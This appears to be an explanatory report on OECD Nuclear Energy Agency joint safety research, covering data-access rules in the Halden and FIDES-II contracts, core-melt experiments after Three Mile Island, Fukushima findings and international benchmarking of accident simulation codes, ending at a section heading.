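IFE finished compiling the reactor's fuel and materials data at the end of 2023. According to NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*, the members received the database in 2024, and organisations in other NEA countries can now request access. DSA has told IFE to keep the falsified results out of such databases and to stop making them available.

The fuel project still had around 80 organisations from 17 countries in its last period, with a budget of about €3.9 million for 2024 to 2026. Russia's membership is suspended. Researchers have been examining irradiated rods and running loss-of-coolant tests at Studsvik, but slow transport of the material from Norway delayed their work. The NEA expects the project to close at the end of 2026, with a final version of the database.

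The research on operators did not need a reactor, and in 2021 it became a separate undertaking, the Halden Human-Technology-Organisation Project. Its current budget is €14.58 million for three years, nearly four times that of the fuel project, according to NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. Its members, EPRI among them, come from 12 countries, including the United States and China. They study digital control rooms, cyber security and how one crew might supervise several small reactors at once. Eight licensed crews took part in experiments at HAMMLAB in 2022 and 2023.

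Norway now seems to pay more of the cost. It promised 21 million kroner a year for 2021 to 2023, according to IFE's *Halden Human Technology Organisation HTO*. Bye (2025), in *IFE Kjernekraft*, gives the total budget for those years as 148 million kroner, which would put Norway's share at about 43%.

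## Who could see and use the results of joint projects?

At Halden, private clients owned the data from the tests they ordered, while members of the joint programme shared their data with each other. Members of other joint projects also share their results with each other, but they can withhold them from non-members for several years. They agree on the rules in the contract they sign before the experiments begin.

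Two contracts written more than twenty years apart show how such rules work. *NRC Participation in OECD Cooperative Project on Reactor Vessel Lower Head Failure* (Travers, 1999) gave the American regulator's commissioners a draft agreement for the Sandia project, which studied how the bottom of a reactor vessel fails when a molten core lies on it. The draft named eight signatories from eight countries, all regulators, research institutes or safety organisations. The other contract, NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* (FIDES-II), runs from October 2022 to March 2027. Its 28 parties include Framatome, Westinghouse and KEPCO Nuclear Fuel, which compete to sell reactor fuel.

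FIDES-II pays for several experiments at different reactors and laboratories. A small core group of members, including the organisation that will run the tests, proposes each experiment and contributes extra money or services. A governing board, on which every member has a seat, decides which proposals to fund.

### Ownership and trade secrets

Under the Sandia draft, a signatory would own any invention from the project in its own country. It would have to let the other signatories use the invention free of charge, and they could pass that right on to others, such as companies in their own countries. The American regulator could hold the copyright in the reports, but every signatory could copy and distribute them.

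In FIDES-II, only the core group owns an experiment's results. Other members may use them only for their own internal research and development. In the HERA experiment, for example, researchers subject heavily used fuel to sudden bursts of power, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory. HERA's core group consists of two American government bodies, Westinghouse, and one research institute each from France and Japan. Framatome is outside the core group, so it can study the data but does not own them. Read strictly, the rule would stop Framatome from selling a service based on the data, and perhaps even from citing them in a licence application.

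The two contracts also differ on what counts as confidential. The Sandia draft protected only trade secrets and know-how that a signatory had acquired before or outside the project. Its examples were computer programs, the chemical composition of materials and manufacturing methods. The owner had to mark such information, and anything already publicly available was not protected. FIDES-II members can mark as confidential almost anything they disclose, including the results of the experiments. If they disclose it in conversation, they have five days to confirm in writing that it is confidential. Information is exempt if the recipient already had it, obtained it lawfully elsewhere or worked it out independently.

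Joint projects differ in whether members must share what they already know. The Sandia signatories were supposed to tell the operating agent about any relevant information they already had and contribute it, unless a contract or law prevented them. If supplying it was expensive, they had to decide unanimously whether to pay. FIDES-II members have no such duty. Each member keeps all its rights to what it developed earlier or independently. When the non-disclosure period ends, the others must return or destroy any confidential information it gave them, but they keep the experimental results.

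INCA, a FIDES-II experiment in the Czech Republic, shows what a fuel company can protect in this way. The researchers planned to put sixteen short, pressurised tubes of different zirconium alloys and coatings into a research reactor at about 300 °C to see how each slowly changed shape. A company that supplies a tube has to let its competitors see how the tube deforms, but does not have to tell them how it made the coating.

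The stricter terms of FIDES-II may have as much to do with its subject as with its date. Fuel companies can sell better cladding, but a company gains few customers from knowing how a vessel fails during a meltdown, and no reactor vendor was due to sign the Sandia agreement.

### Exports, votes and withdrawal

Export controls are national laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can apply to drawings and conversations as well as shipments of fuel. The Sandia draft had no specific clause on export controls, but the contract for each FIDES-II experiment must include one. The table compares this and other rules on membership.

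| Subject | Sandia draft | FIDES-II |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful purposes | A mention in the preamble only | Members may cooperate only for peaceful purposes and in line with their shared non-proliferation objectives |
| Export control | Members follow their national laws | Members also set rules for exporting nuclear materials and information in each experiment |
| Joining | Organisations from OECD countries, if every member agrees | Organisations from NEA countries, if every member agrees |
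| Voting without consensus | One vote each, with a two-thirds majority of votes cast | Approval from members who provide two-thirds of the funds |
| Leaving | Six months' notice before the start of a financial year | Six months' notice at any time |
| Data after leaving | No specific rule | The member keeps earlier results unless the board unanimously decides otherwise, and must still protect them |

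Each member of the Sandia project had one vote, although the Czech institute would have paid $6,000 and the United States $1 million. If all eight members voted, any three could block a decision. The Czech, Finnish and Swedish members could have done so together while paying 3.4% of the cost. The United States had a veto only over insurance and decisions that might affect the safety of the tests and staff.

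Organisations that contribute more money to FIDES-II have more voting power. American organisations provide about 22% of its funds, French ones 19% and Japanese ones 17%. No single country can block a decision, but any two of these three can if all their organisations vote together. Admitting a new member, however, requires unanimity, so even the smallest contributor can keep another organisation out.

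Neither contract has a procedure for expelling a member that pays its share and follows the rules. A member that breaks the rules has 60 days after receiving a formal notice to fix the breach, or it is treated as having withdrawn. The NEA lists Russia as suspended from the Halden fuel project, but neither the Sandia draft nor FIDES-II provides for suspension.

FIDES-II is a contract under French law, not a treaty. If members cannot settle a dispute through the board or the NEA, they can take it to an arbitrator in Paris only if both sides agree in writing. A company whose confidential data leaked could therefore not quickly force the other side into arbitration.

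### From participants to the Data Bank

The ATLAS project is typical of how results eventually reach outsiders. From 2014 to 2017, its participants paid for tests on a South Korean loop that simulates accidents in reactor cooling circuits. Participants in such projects receive the measurements while the work is still going on. For instance, the operating agent at Sandia had to send them a short report within two weeks of each test and the checked data within eight weeks.

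When a project ends, a non-disclosure period begins that typically lasts three years, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. For the ATLAS project, it would have lasted until 2020. During this period, participants can use the data to improve their own safety codes, while outsiders see only what the participants agree to publish.

Most projects then give their data to the NEA Data Bank, which stores computer programs and experimental results and distributes them on request. Its packages for safety projects include ATLAS. NEA publishes a summary of each package, with a link for requesting access. Requesters must be professionally affiliated with an organisation in an NEA member country. NEA (2022) reports that the Data Bank receives several thousand requests a year for its programs and other materials, and checks each request against the relevant rules before releasing the material. In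 2019 the Data Bank attached restrictions to all its safety-project packages, according to NEA's *Upcoming training courses*.

An engineer at a German utility can ask for the ATLAS data even if the utility never contributed to the project. But this is not open publication. An engineer at a power station in Pakistan, which does not belong to the NEA, cannot use this route, and neither can a journalist in Paris with no tie to a qualifying organisation.

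Outsiders may still be able to read a project's conclusions. According to the NEA, researchers in the Halden human-technology-organisation project presented 57 conference papers and published 23 journal articles and book chapters between 2021 and 2023. An article may be enough for someone who wants to know what a study found, but someone testing a safety code usually needs the measurements and a precise description of the apparatus.

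FIDES-II departs from the usual three-year wait. Unless its board chooses another period, outsiders must wait until October 2031, nine years after the contract took effect and four and a half years after the present contract expires. The same date applies to every experiment. INCA's first samples came out of the reactor in November 2023, so their results could remain restricted for almost eight years. In another experiment, researchers will irradiate coated cladding at the Czech power station at Temelín and examine it between 2028 and 2032, so the last results may arrive after the default period has ended.

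FIDES-II members must deposit their results with the NEA, and Fleming (2025) lists FIDES data among the Data Bank's holdings. Depositing data does not make them available to outsiders, because the non-disclosure period still applies.

### Approved third parties

Some organisations can see results early without becoming members. NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2026) lists 20 parties to the human-technology-organisation project and 48 approved third parties. One third party is State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC), a Chinese state-owned electricity company that was already on the third-party list in the 2022 agreement of the same name. SPIC's group includes the Shanghai Nuclear Engineering Research and Design Institute (SNERDI), which designs reactors and is a full party to the project.

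Under the FIDES-II contract, members can usually share results with an approved third party during the non-disclosure period without asking the board each time. They can also invite it to discussions of confidential information without notifying the board, which they must do for other outsiders. The board can vary these permissions between organisations, but an approved third party has no vote and does not own the results.

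SPIC's rights are probably similar. The Halden project lists its members and approved third parties in the same two appendices as FIDES-II. Its German entry covers public bodies that need "access to Project Results and/or Confidential Information for peaceful purposes". If SPIC has comparable access, it can see research on, for example, how control-room staff tell a cyber attack from an equipment fault. The U.S. Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission help pay for that research.

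Most of the other third parties are also companies or public bodies with an interest in a member's work. They include Japanese electricity companies, British engineering firms and the American members of the Electric Power Research Institute, so the 48 entries cover many more than 48 organisations. All of these third parties come from countries that have a full party. The Czech research institute ÚJV Řež was a member until December 2025. The Czech electricity company ČEZ appears as a third party in NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2025), but was no longer listed by June 2026. Access therefore seems to depend on having a member from the same country.

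A third party can be harder to remove than to add. The FIDES-II board seeks consensus on adding one, but members who provide two-thirds of the funds can approve it if others object. Removing one or reducing its permissions requires unanimity, so the member that brought it in can block either change.

Access also does not depend only on NEA membership. China is not a member, but China's SNERDI helps pay for the Halden project and receives its results before organisations in an NEA country that has not joined. FIDES-II, by contrast, accepts applications only from organisations with headquarters in NEA countries. Export concerns may be part of the reason, since FIDES-II members test fuel and cladding, which raise more export questions than studies of control-room crews. They cannot be the whole reason, because China also takes part in the Halden fuel project.

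### Benefits and costs of restricting the data

The delay gives organisations a reason to pay instead of waiting for free data. This matters more in FIDES-II than in an ordinary joint project because membership costs more. Its 28 members promised about €13.6 million for the second three-year period, or roughly €162,000 each per year. That is more than four times the €36,000 a year that a partner paid in an average project up to 2011. FIDES-II also restricts its data for longer, which is consistent with the higher price.

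It is harder to show that the restriction caused anyone to join. All the original parties remained in the contributions table for the second period, and total funding stayed almost unchanged. Several members increased their payments by 10%, and only the Spanish research centre CIEMAT reduced its share, by half. But members also get a say in the tests, so some might have paid even if FIDES-II had published everything immediately. The Sandia draft had no fixed non-disclosure period and still named seven foreign partners, although the United States was to pay more than half the cost.

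Restrictions more plausibly help to attract fuel companies. Framatome and Westinghouse would have little reason to bring new materials to a joint test if they had to give up their manufacturing secrets. FIDES-II lets them protect those secrets while sharing evidence about how the materials behave. Competing companies joined, which suggests that they found the terms acceptable.

The main drawback is that useful safety information may reach some operators and regulators years late. Poland belongs to the NEA and is preparing to build its first power reactors, but no Polish organisation is a party to FIDES-II. Unless the board approves earlier release, Polish engineers will have to wait until October 2031 for the underlying data.

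The restriction could also delay bad news. A member needs the board's written approval to publish a result, and members providing more than a third of the funds can block that approval. The contract does not require members to release an urgent safety finding early. Regulators on the board would know about the finding, but regulators in countries outside the project might not.

Export controls restrict access further. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that they may prevent a project from adding members and advises organisers to address this during planning. The agency also wants to help countries that are new to nuclear power take part. Export controls can hinder this, since a country with little experience may have the most to learn from safety data but also face the strictest export checks.

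Finally, data can disappear before outsiders are allowed to use them. An archive may contain the final numbers but lack the raw measurements or the reports explaining how staff set up the equipment. Restricting access leaves fewer people able to notice these gaps or keep another copy, though it does not cause the gaps. NEA's *Preservation of Key Experimental Datasets for Nuclear Safety* (2026) reports that the CSNI took up the problem of preserving important data. FIDES-II's plans recommend organising the archive early, while the people who ran the tests can still correct mistakes and supply missing information.

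FIDES-II members receive data without any warranty of accuracy or completeness and use them at their own risk. The falsified private tests at Halden show that this risk is real. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends keeping both raw and processed data, along with the technical reports needed to interpret them. It also recommends collecting data that it cannot distribute freely because of commercial or export restrictions, and agreeing separately with the owners on who may use them.

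## What did joint research on core-melt accidents find after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl?

FIDES-II members study fuel rods that deform or burst while most of the core stays intact. Members of other joint projects have studied what happens when the core melts. These experiments are especially expensive because some need temperatures near 3,000 °C and strict control of radioactive material. The table gives the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's figures for the main projects.

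| Project | Years | Site | Budget | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island vessel project | 1988–1993 | Laboratories in eight countries | $9.0 million | How close did the vessel come to failing? |
| RASPLAV | 1994–2000 | Kurchatov Institute, Moscow | $11.9 million | Can a vessel hold a molten core? |
| Sandia lower head project | 1998–2002 | Sandia, United States | $1.9 million | When and where does a hot vessel break? |
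| MASCA | 2000–2007 | Mainly Kurchatov Institute | $3 million, then $1 million a year | How do corium and steel interact? |
| MCCI | 2002–2010 | Argonne, United States | $1.1–1.2 million a year | Can water stop corium from eroding concrete? |
| THAI | 2007–2009 | Eschborn, Germany | €2.8 million | How do hydrogen, iodine and fine particles behave in a containment? |
| Behaviour of Iodine | 2007–2011 | Chalk River, Canada | C$1.5 million | What puts iodine into the air? |
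| SERENA | 2008–2012 | France and South Korea | €2.6 million | How violent is a steam explosion? |

### From an uncovered core to a release

Once steam surrounds the top of the core, the cladding bursts at roughly 800 °C. Above about 1,200 °C, its reaction with steam gives off enough heat to keep raising its temperature:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

Each tonne of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 kg of hydrogen. Control rods and steel parts melt early. Uranium dioxide on its own stays solid up to about 2,850 °C, but molten zirconium dissolves some of it well below that. The mixture runs down and freezes into a crust on cooler parts, and a pool of corium grows above the crust. If the crust breaks, corium pours into the lower head, the bowl-shaped bottom of the reactor vessel.

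If the reactor vessel fails at high pressure, it can spray corium into the containment as fine droplets, which heat the air and may ignite hydrogen. Later research showed that this is unlikely to break the containment, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Hot gas at high pressure can also burst the steam generator tubes, letting radioactive material bypass the containment. For both reasons, operators need a way to lower the pressure during a severe accident.

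At low pressure, corium drops into the concrete pit under the vessel. A steam explosion or a hydrogen fire can break the containment within hours, while gas build-up or floor erosion may take days to do so. A late failure is usually less harmful, partly because many radioactive particles have settled by then.

### How close did the Three Mile Island vessel come to failing?

At first, specialists greatly underestimated the damage at Three Mile Island. *Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994) cites an engineering magazine that reported in November 1979 that the fuel pellets had suffered minimal damage. In fact, at least 45% of the core, or 62 tonnes, had melted, and about 19 tonnes of the molten material had reached the lower head of the reactor vessel. In October 1987 the American regulator proposed an international project to find out how this material had affected the vessel, and eleven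 countries signed the agreement.

The plant's owner gave the team 30 days to take samples. Technicians worked from a shielded platform 12 metres above the lower head, cutting steel under water without breaching the vessel or seriously weakening it. Unexpected problems took up the first half of that time. In the second half, in February 1990, they removed 15 pieces of steel, each about half as thick as the 13.7 cm wall, along with 14 instrument nozzles and two guide tubes. The sampling used about half the project's budget.

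Steel's hardness and grain structure change at known temperatures, so researchers could estimate how hot the samples had been by comparing them with equivalent steel heated to a series of temperatures. They found a hot spot about 1 m by 0.8 m where the inner surface had reached between 1,075 and 1,100 °C for as long as 30 minutes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary gives a slightly lower temperature of about 1,300 kelvin, or 1,030 °C. Away from the hot spot, the steel had generally stayed below 727 °C. Laboratories in different countries independently confirmed the estimates, a check that the private clients at Halden did not have.

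The reactor's pressure was the main threat to the hot steel. In a thin spherical shell, the stress in the wall is approximately

*pR* / 2*t*,

where *p* is the pressure inside, *R* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. The pressure was about 10 megapascals, or 100 times that of the atmosphere. For a radius of about 2.2 m and a wall 0.137 m thick, the stress comes to about 80 megapascals. Steel at 1,100 °C cannot carry that for long, so the vessel survived only because the steel around the hot spot stayed much cooler.

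Calculations at the time could not explain why the steel had stayed cool. Samples of the debris suggested that the corium had cooled slowly, over many hours. Assuming this, analysts calculated that the vessel should have broken within two hours of the corium's arrival, because the operators had closed a valve and the pressure had risen again. But the steel samples showed that the lower head had cooled within those two hours. Rubin and Beckjord suggest that water entered cracks in the debris and a narrow gap between the debris and the steel. Accident codes did not model this cooling. The researchers could not measure it, so they never calculated how close the vessel had come to failing.

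The practical lessons were clearer. Operators should control the pressure and keep trying to get water into the vessel even after the core has melted, but they should not expect this to work immediately. At Three Mile Island, the molten pool kept growing for about 25 minutes after emergency injection resumed, because a crust kept the water out.

The Sandia project then supplied measurements that the vessel calculations had lacked. Researchers heated models of the lower head under pressure until they broke. Evenly heated models without openings stretched by about 30% before failing, but models with openings for instrument tubes failed after stretching much less. The breaks were usually local, and occurred where the stress was highest relative to the steel's strength.

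### Holding a molten core inside the vessel

Operators may be able to keep corium in the reactor vessel by flooding the pit around the vessel. The water boils on the outside of the steel and carries heat away, so the outer part of the wall stays strong even if the inner part melts. Engineers call this in-vessel melt retention. It works only if the heat passing through each part of the wall stays below a limit called the critical heat flux. Above that limit, a film of steam keeps the water off the metal, and the wall quickly overheats.

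The most dangerous place can be near the top of the pool. Molten steel is normally lighter than molten oxide fuel and floats on it. The steel layer takes in heat from below across its whole area and passes much of it sideways into the vessel wall. If no heat escaped through the top, a round layer of radius *R* and depth *H* would have to balance

*q*(wall) × 2π*RH* = *q*(below) × π*R*²,

where *q* is the heat passing through each square metre. The heat flux at the wall is therefore *R*/2*H* times the flux from below. In a vessel with a radius of 2 m, a layer 50 cm deep doubles the flux and a layer 20 cm deep multiplies it by five. In reality some heat escapes through the top, but a thin layer of steel is still more dangerous than a thick one.

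Most earlier researchers had studied molten pools with substitute materials. At the Kurchatov Institute, the RASPLAV team used uranium dioxide, zirconium dioxide and zirconium, and heated the largest samples electrically. In *NRC Participation in the OECD/NEA Sponsored RASPLAV-Phase II Project*, Thompson (1997) told the American regulator's commissioners that the team's first large test, in October 1996, was the first to melt 200 kg of real core materials at severe-accident temperatures. Developing the heaters and instruments had taken longer than planned, so the team expected to complete two large and two smaller tests by mid-1997 instead of five large ones. The results so far broadly agreed with those from substitute materials and had revealed no new phenomena.

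That view did not last. Asmolov and Tsurikov report in *MASCA Project* that two of RASPLAV's four large melts separated into layers, although each had started as a uniform mixture. The lower layer was richer in uranium and the upper one in zirconium.

Researchers in the follow-up project, MASCA, traced this partly to carbon. Small samples of the melt separated clearly only if they contained more than 0.2% carbon by mass, and one of the large RASPLAV melts had contained roughly 0.3%. A real core might not contain enough. Some reactors have control rods made of boron carbide, which Asmolov and Tsurikov put at 0.25 to 0.5% of the core's mass. Only about a fifth of boron carbide is carbon, so the rods would add at most about 0.1% carbon to the melt, although the boron may have an effect of its own.

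MASCA's researchers also found that molten steel takes up uranium and zirconium from the corium, becomes denser and sinks if much of the zirconium has not yet oxidised. This effect matters more for reactors. In the largest test, the resulting metal's density ranged from 9.0 grams per cubic centimetre, where it contained 23% uranium, to 10.7, where it contained 52%. The molten corium had a density of about 7.5. The process was slower with more corium. With about 300 g, the metal took up all the uranium it could and sank within 15 minutes. With about 45 kg of molten corium, the steel took up 3.1 kg of uranium and could have absorbed another 2.2 kg.

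The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency credits RASPLAV with discovering iron's influence on molten corium. According to Asmolov and Tsurikov, however, RASPLAV showed that corium could form layers, and the tests with iron and steel were done in MASCA.

The sinking metal can help or harm the vessel. If all the steel sinks, no light layer remains at the top to concentrate heat on the wall. If only some sinks, the remaining layer is thinner and heats the wall more intensely. The layers may also change places as more steel melts or more zirconium oxidises. The source of the heat moves too, because radioactive molybdenum and ruthenium collect in the metal, while strontium, barium, cerium and lanthanum stay in the oxide.

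Finland has approved melt retention for its Loviisa plant, and Westinghouse included it in its AP600 and AP1000 designs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Getting to the core of the problem* reports that analysts used RASPLAV's measurements of corium to assess Loviisa, whose two reactors each produce about 500 MW of electricity. Retention is harder in larger reactors because the heat from the core increases more than the area of the vessel wall.

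Researchers have since reconsidered retention for reactors of around 1,000 MW. A group of 23 organisations led by IRSN developed an assessment that accounts for layers of melt changing places, which earlier assessments had neglected. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, quotes a warning that the benefits become questionable if the residual risk exceeds 10%. The IAEA also has a research project on the scientific basis for retention, whose subjects include layering, according to the Lithuanian Energy Institute. Findings from RASPLAV and MASCA helped to justify retention at one plant but made it harder to justify at others.

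### Corium on concrete and in water

If corium leaves the reactor vessel, operators can flood the pit below and try to cool the melt from above. The MCCI researchers at Argonne tested whether water could get far enough into the melt before a crust sealed it off. Cooling worked less well as the melt absorbed more concrete, so it is better to flood the pit early. In their final large test, they placed 900 kg of melt, 28 cm deep, on concrete and added water about a minute later. The melt solidified well before it reached water nozzles that the team had buried 27.5 cm deep in the concrete in case flooding failed.

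The type of concrete also mattered. Corium eroded American limestone concrete at a similar rate downwards and sideways, but it eroded the siliceous concrete common in Europe much faster sideways than downwards. A containment designer who considered only the thickness of the floor could miss a threat to the walls. MCCI did not settle what happens when the corium contains a lot of metal, which may form a separate layer.

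Flooding the pit before the vessel fails creates another problem, because corium falling into the water may cause a steam explosion. Researchers in the first SERENA programme compared computer calculations and concluded that an explosion inside the vessel would not threaten the containment, but they could not rule out damage from an explosion outside the vessel. They therefore began experiments at two facilities. KROTOS, in France, has a narrow geometry that makes the basic process easier to measure, while TROI, in South Korea, uses more melt and has a geometry closer to that of a reactor pit.

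Earlier tests had suggested that oxide corium might resist violent explosions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If so, operators could flood the pit in advance with more confidence. Lowering the pressure in the vessel involves a similar trade-off. Rubin and Beckjord cite work suggesting that low pressure may make a steam explosion easier to trigger, but say that most experts would still lower the pressure.

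### Hydrogen and iodine in the containment

Plant owners can remove hydrogen with passive recombiners, boxes of catalyst plates on which hydrogen combines with oxygen to form water. They need no electricity, but they work slowly and can ignite the gas if there is too much hydrogen. The THAI team carried out 70 tests on hydrogen, recombiners and radioactive materials. They checked whether helium, which earlier researchers had used because it does not burn, was a fair substitute for hydrogen. They also tested whether iodine compounds and other materials released in an accident would interfere with the recombiners. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says the project gave an almost complete picture of how recombiners perform in typical accidents. The members left it to a second project to study how recombiners behave when there is very little oxygen and how hydrogen burns while water sprays are running.

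The main experiments on the release of radioactive material were the Phebus FP tests at Cadarache, in southern France. They ran outside the NEA, in cooperation with the European Commission, but involved nearly all NEA member countries. In five tests between 1993 and 2004, researchers melted small amounts of reactor fuel and passed the gases and particles through a model cooling circuit into a model containment. The fuel lost its shape at lower temperatures than many had expected. Silver from a control rod captured much of the iodine in the water, but some iodine still reached the containment as a gas. Iodine is a concern because the thyroid absorbs it and because particle filters do not stop its gaseous compounds.

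Nuclear Engineering International reports that Phebus FP data also pointed to the formation of organic iodine, which can escape through leaks or filtered vents and may require extra equipment to remove. Containment paint is one possible source. Researchers ran more than 50 tests at Chalk River on how iodine sticks to surfaces and how irradiated paint turns it into organic compounds.

### What changed in plants

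Plant owners now have written guidelines for severe accidents, including instructions for lowering the pressure and flooding the pit. Many have installed recombiners. Designers of the European EPR reactor included a large area under the vessel where corium can spread out and cool, rather than relying on the vessel to hold it. Joint projects supplied evidence for such measures, but it is rarely possible to credit one project with a particular change, since national research, regulators and plant owners all contributed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says experiments are often an essential part of resolving a safety issue but "seldom the final word".

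Most of the joint experiments followed from the Three Mile Island accident. Rempe, Farmer and colleagues write in *Revisiting Insights from Three Mile Island Unit 2* (2012) that the accident led industry and regulators to strengthen their strategies against severe accidents. The vessel project used the damaged reactor's remains, and the Sandia project began because calculations for that reactor's vessel were inadequate. RASPLAV and MASCA also dealt with the vessel of a water-cooled reactor.

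Chernobyl's influence is harder to trace. Its reactor had no comparable steel vessel, and none of the projects in the table reproduced its sudden surge of power. The accident left solidified corium in the rooms below the reactor, and scientists from the Kurchatov Institute studied it before RASPLAV began. The accident also showed how far radioactive material could travel, and probably made governments more willing to pay for protection against large releases. After Chernobyl, West Germany decided to fit filtered vents, which release gas to keep the containment from bursting, as Sweden had already decided to do after Three Mile Island.

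### What Fukushima confirmed and overturned

In 2012 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that Fukushima might force researchers to revisit some of these conclusions. Joint analysis began that year with BSAF, which ran until 2018 and in which national teams used their own computer codes to reconstruct the three meltdowns. Members of later projects have studied the properties of the debris and evidence from inside the buildings, and another project, FACE, began in 2022.

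The BSAF teams mostly agreed that corium had melted through the vessel of Unit 1, but they agreed less about Units 2 and 3. Robots later photographed what appeared to be fuel debris beneath all three vessels, which contradicted the calculations in which all the corium stayed inside Unit 2's vessel. In 2023 a robot found that much of the concrete in the lower part of Unit 1's vessel support was missing, while the steel reinforcing bars still stood. This was evidence that corium had eroded the concrete, but if it had simply melted through the wall, it should have destroyed the bars too.

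At Fukushima, hydrogen proved as dangerous as researchers had feared, but it exploded in the reactor buildings rather than in the containments, which they had studied most. The containments were filled with nitrogen to prevent fires. Hydrogen leaked from them into the surrounding buildings, which had no recombiners.

The spent fuel in the Unit 4 storage pool at Fukushima Daiichi turned out to be largely intact. After an explosion wrecked the unit's building, many specialists had feared that the pool had lost water and the fuel had overheated. The hydrogen that exploded had most likely come from Unit 3 through shared pipes. In 2012, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cited Unit 4 as a reminder that a pool without cooling could lead to serious fuel damage, which is a real danger even though it did not happen there.

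Very few samples of the melted cores at Fukushima Daiichi have been recovered. The plant's owner, TEPCO, retrieved the first piece of debris from Unit 2 in November 2024, weighing about 0.7 grams, and a second of about 0.2 grams in April 2025. The three damaged reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of debris. In July 2025 TEPCO postponed large-scale removal until at least 2037, 26 years after the accident. At Three Mile Island, where the reactor vessel did not fail, technicians took almost eleven years to obtain the first steel samples from the vessel's lower head.

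## How did countries check one another's accident simulations?

The teams that reconstructed the Fukushima meltdowns could eventually compare their calculations with photographs from inside the plant, but a regulator considering a reactor licence can't break the main coolant pipe of a working power station to check the applicant's safety code. Since the mid-1970s the CSNI has organised about fifty international standard problems to test such calculations. In each one, teams from several countries simulate the same experiment and compare their results with the measurements.

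### Why licences depend on calculations

A code for loss-of-coolant accidents divides the reactor's pipes and vessels into small volumes called nodes. It calculates how the mass, momentum and energy of the water and steam in each node change over time. Developers simplify the physics to keep the equations manageable. For example, they use one average speed across a pipe, although water moves faster in the middle than at the wall. They also leave out some of the ways steam and water affect each other, and users have to supply part of the missing information.

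Regulators at first allowed for these errors by requiring pessimistic assumptions. American rules, for instance, limited the temperature of the fuel cladding to 1,204 °C, and applicants' calculations had to stay below that limit even with prescribed, unfavourable models. Since about 1989 the rules have also allowed realistic, or "best-estimate", calculations. Applicants who use these must estimate the uncertainty and show at least a 95% probability that the plant stays within the limits.

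Operators had a commercial reason to want this change. A realistic calculation usually gives a lower temperature than a pessimistic one, which can leave room to run the reactor at higher power. But a realistic calculation removes some of the hidden safety margin, so regulators needed to know how wrong the codes could be.

### From an experiment to a comparison

The organisers of a standard problem first choose a well-instrumented experiment that is relevant to real plants. They then write a specification that describes the facility, the starting conditions and the times at which valves and pumps operate, and lists the quantities each team must calculate. Every team builds its own model of the facility, runs its code and submits the results by a deadline. The organisers plot all the results against the measurements, the teams meet to discuss the differences, and the CSNI publishes a report.

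In a blind exercise, the organisers withhold the measurements until the teams have submitted their results, while in an open exercise the teams can see the measurements as they work. A blind exercise is the stronger test because a simulation code has many inputs that nobody knows exactly, and a team that has seen the measurements can adjust those inputs until its results match, even if two errors are cancelling each other out. Such a model may fail on a different accident. Open exercises are more useful for finding out why a calculation was wrong, since a team can change one part of its model at a time and see whether the fit improves.

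One experiment covers only some of what can happen in a reactor. The CSNI's experts have therefore drawn up validation matrices, tables that list the important phenomena and the experiments in which each occurs. A code developer can use a matrix to choose a balanced set of tests, and a regulator can use it to spot a developer who has reported only the tests on which the code did well.

### LOFT test L2-5

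On 16 June 1982, before LOFT became a joint project, its crew in Idaho opened two valves to imitate a complete break in a main coolant pipe. They switched off the pumps within a second so that flow through the core would stagnate. They also delayed the emergency injection, as if the plant had lost outside power and was waiting for its diesel generators. The hottest cladding reached 1,062 kelvin (789 °C) at 12.5 seconds, then dipped before reaching 1,077 kelvin at 28.5 seconds. Water had cooled the whole core by about 65 seconds.

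The test was the thirteenth standard problem. Burtt and Crowton (1983) compared the results in *International Standard Problem 13 (LOFT Experiment L2-5) Preliminary Comparison Report*. Eleven teams from nine countries submitted twelve calculations using five codes. Eight calculations counted as blind because the teams had handed in their models before the test.

The blind teams calculated the pressures fairly well but the cladding temperatures less accurately. Their predicted times for the peak temperature ranged from 10 to 50 seconds after the break. Only the British team came within five seconds of the actual time, and its peak of 1,155 kelvin was 78 kelvin too high. Nearly all the blind teams overestimated how much water would escape. The Swedish team's estimate was about 50% too high after 30 seconds.

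The teams' calculations of the flow through the break show how much freedom they had. Most took the flow from a standard formula and multiplied it by a correction factor, which ranged from 0.6 to 1. They used several formulas, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but a team that had seen the measured flow could easily have chosen a factor to match it.

The four open calculations were not clearly better. Their teams could change their models after the test, but the calculated temperatures still peaked anywhere between 5 and 50 seconds. Four calculations are too few to judge the value of open exercises, but these suggest that the physics was hard to reproduce even when teams knew the results.

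### The same test, twenty years later

In 2004 the CSNI began a programme called BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods – Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation) and returned to L2-5. The organisers first had to write a new specification, which required reviewing several thousand pages. D'Auria (2005), in *Input and output specifications for the LOFT L2-5 Experiment*, explains that the original descriptions of the facility and the test conditions were unsatisfactory.

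According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase II Report* (2006), 14 teams from 13 organisations in 11 countries simulated the test, using seven codes. One team came from Gidropress, the Russian reactor designer, although Russia was not then a member of the NEA. All the teams could see the measurements, which had been available for two decades.

Their results still differed considerably. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) gives calculated peak cladding temperatures from 970 to 1,250 kelvin, compared with a measured first peak of 1,062 kelvin. Even the highest result was more than 200 kelvin below the American limit, so every team would have correctly concluded that the cladding stayed within it. With a smaller margin, the same spread could have put the teams on opposite sides of the limit.

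The organisers had set a maximum average error for each calculation, and all 14 teams met it. Because a low average can include one large error, a calculation could qualify and still overestimate the peak temperature, the number that matters most to a regulator, by 188 kelvin.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that the BEMUSE results were less scattered than those of the original exercise, and credits better codes and, above all, better methods of analysis. That may be right, but the comparison is not fair, because most of the original calculations were blind, while the BEMUSE teams knew the outcome of the test and had a better description of it.

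### The user effect

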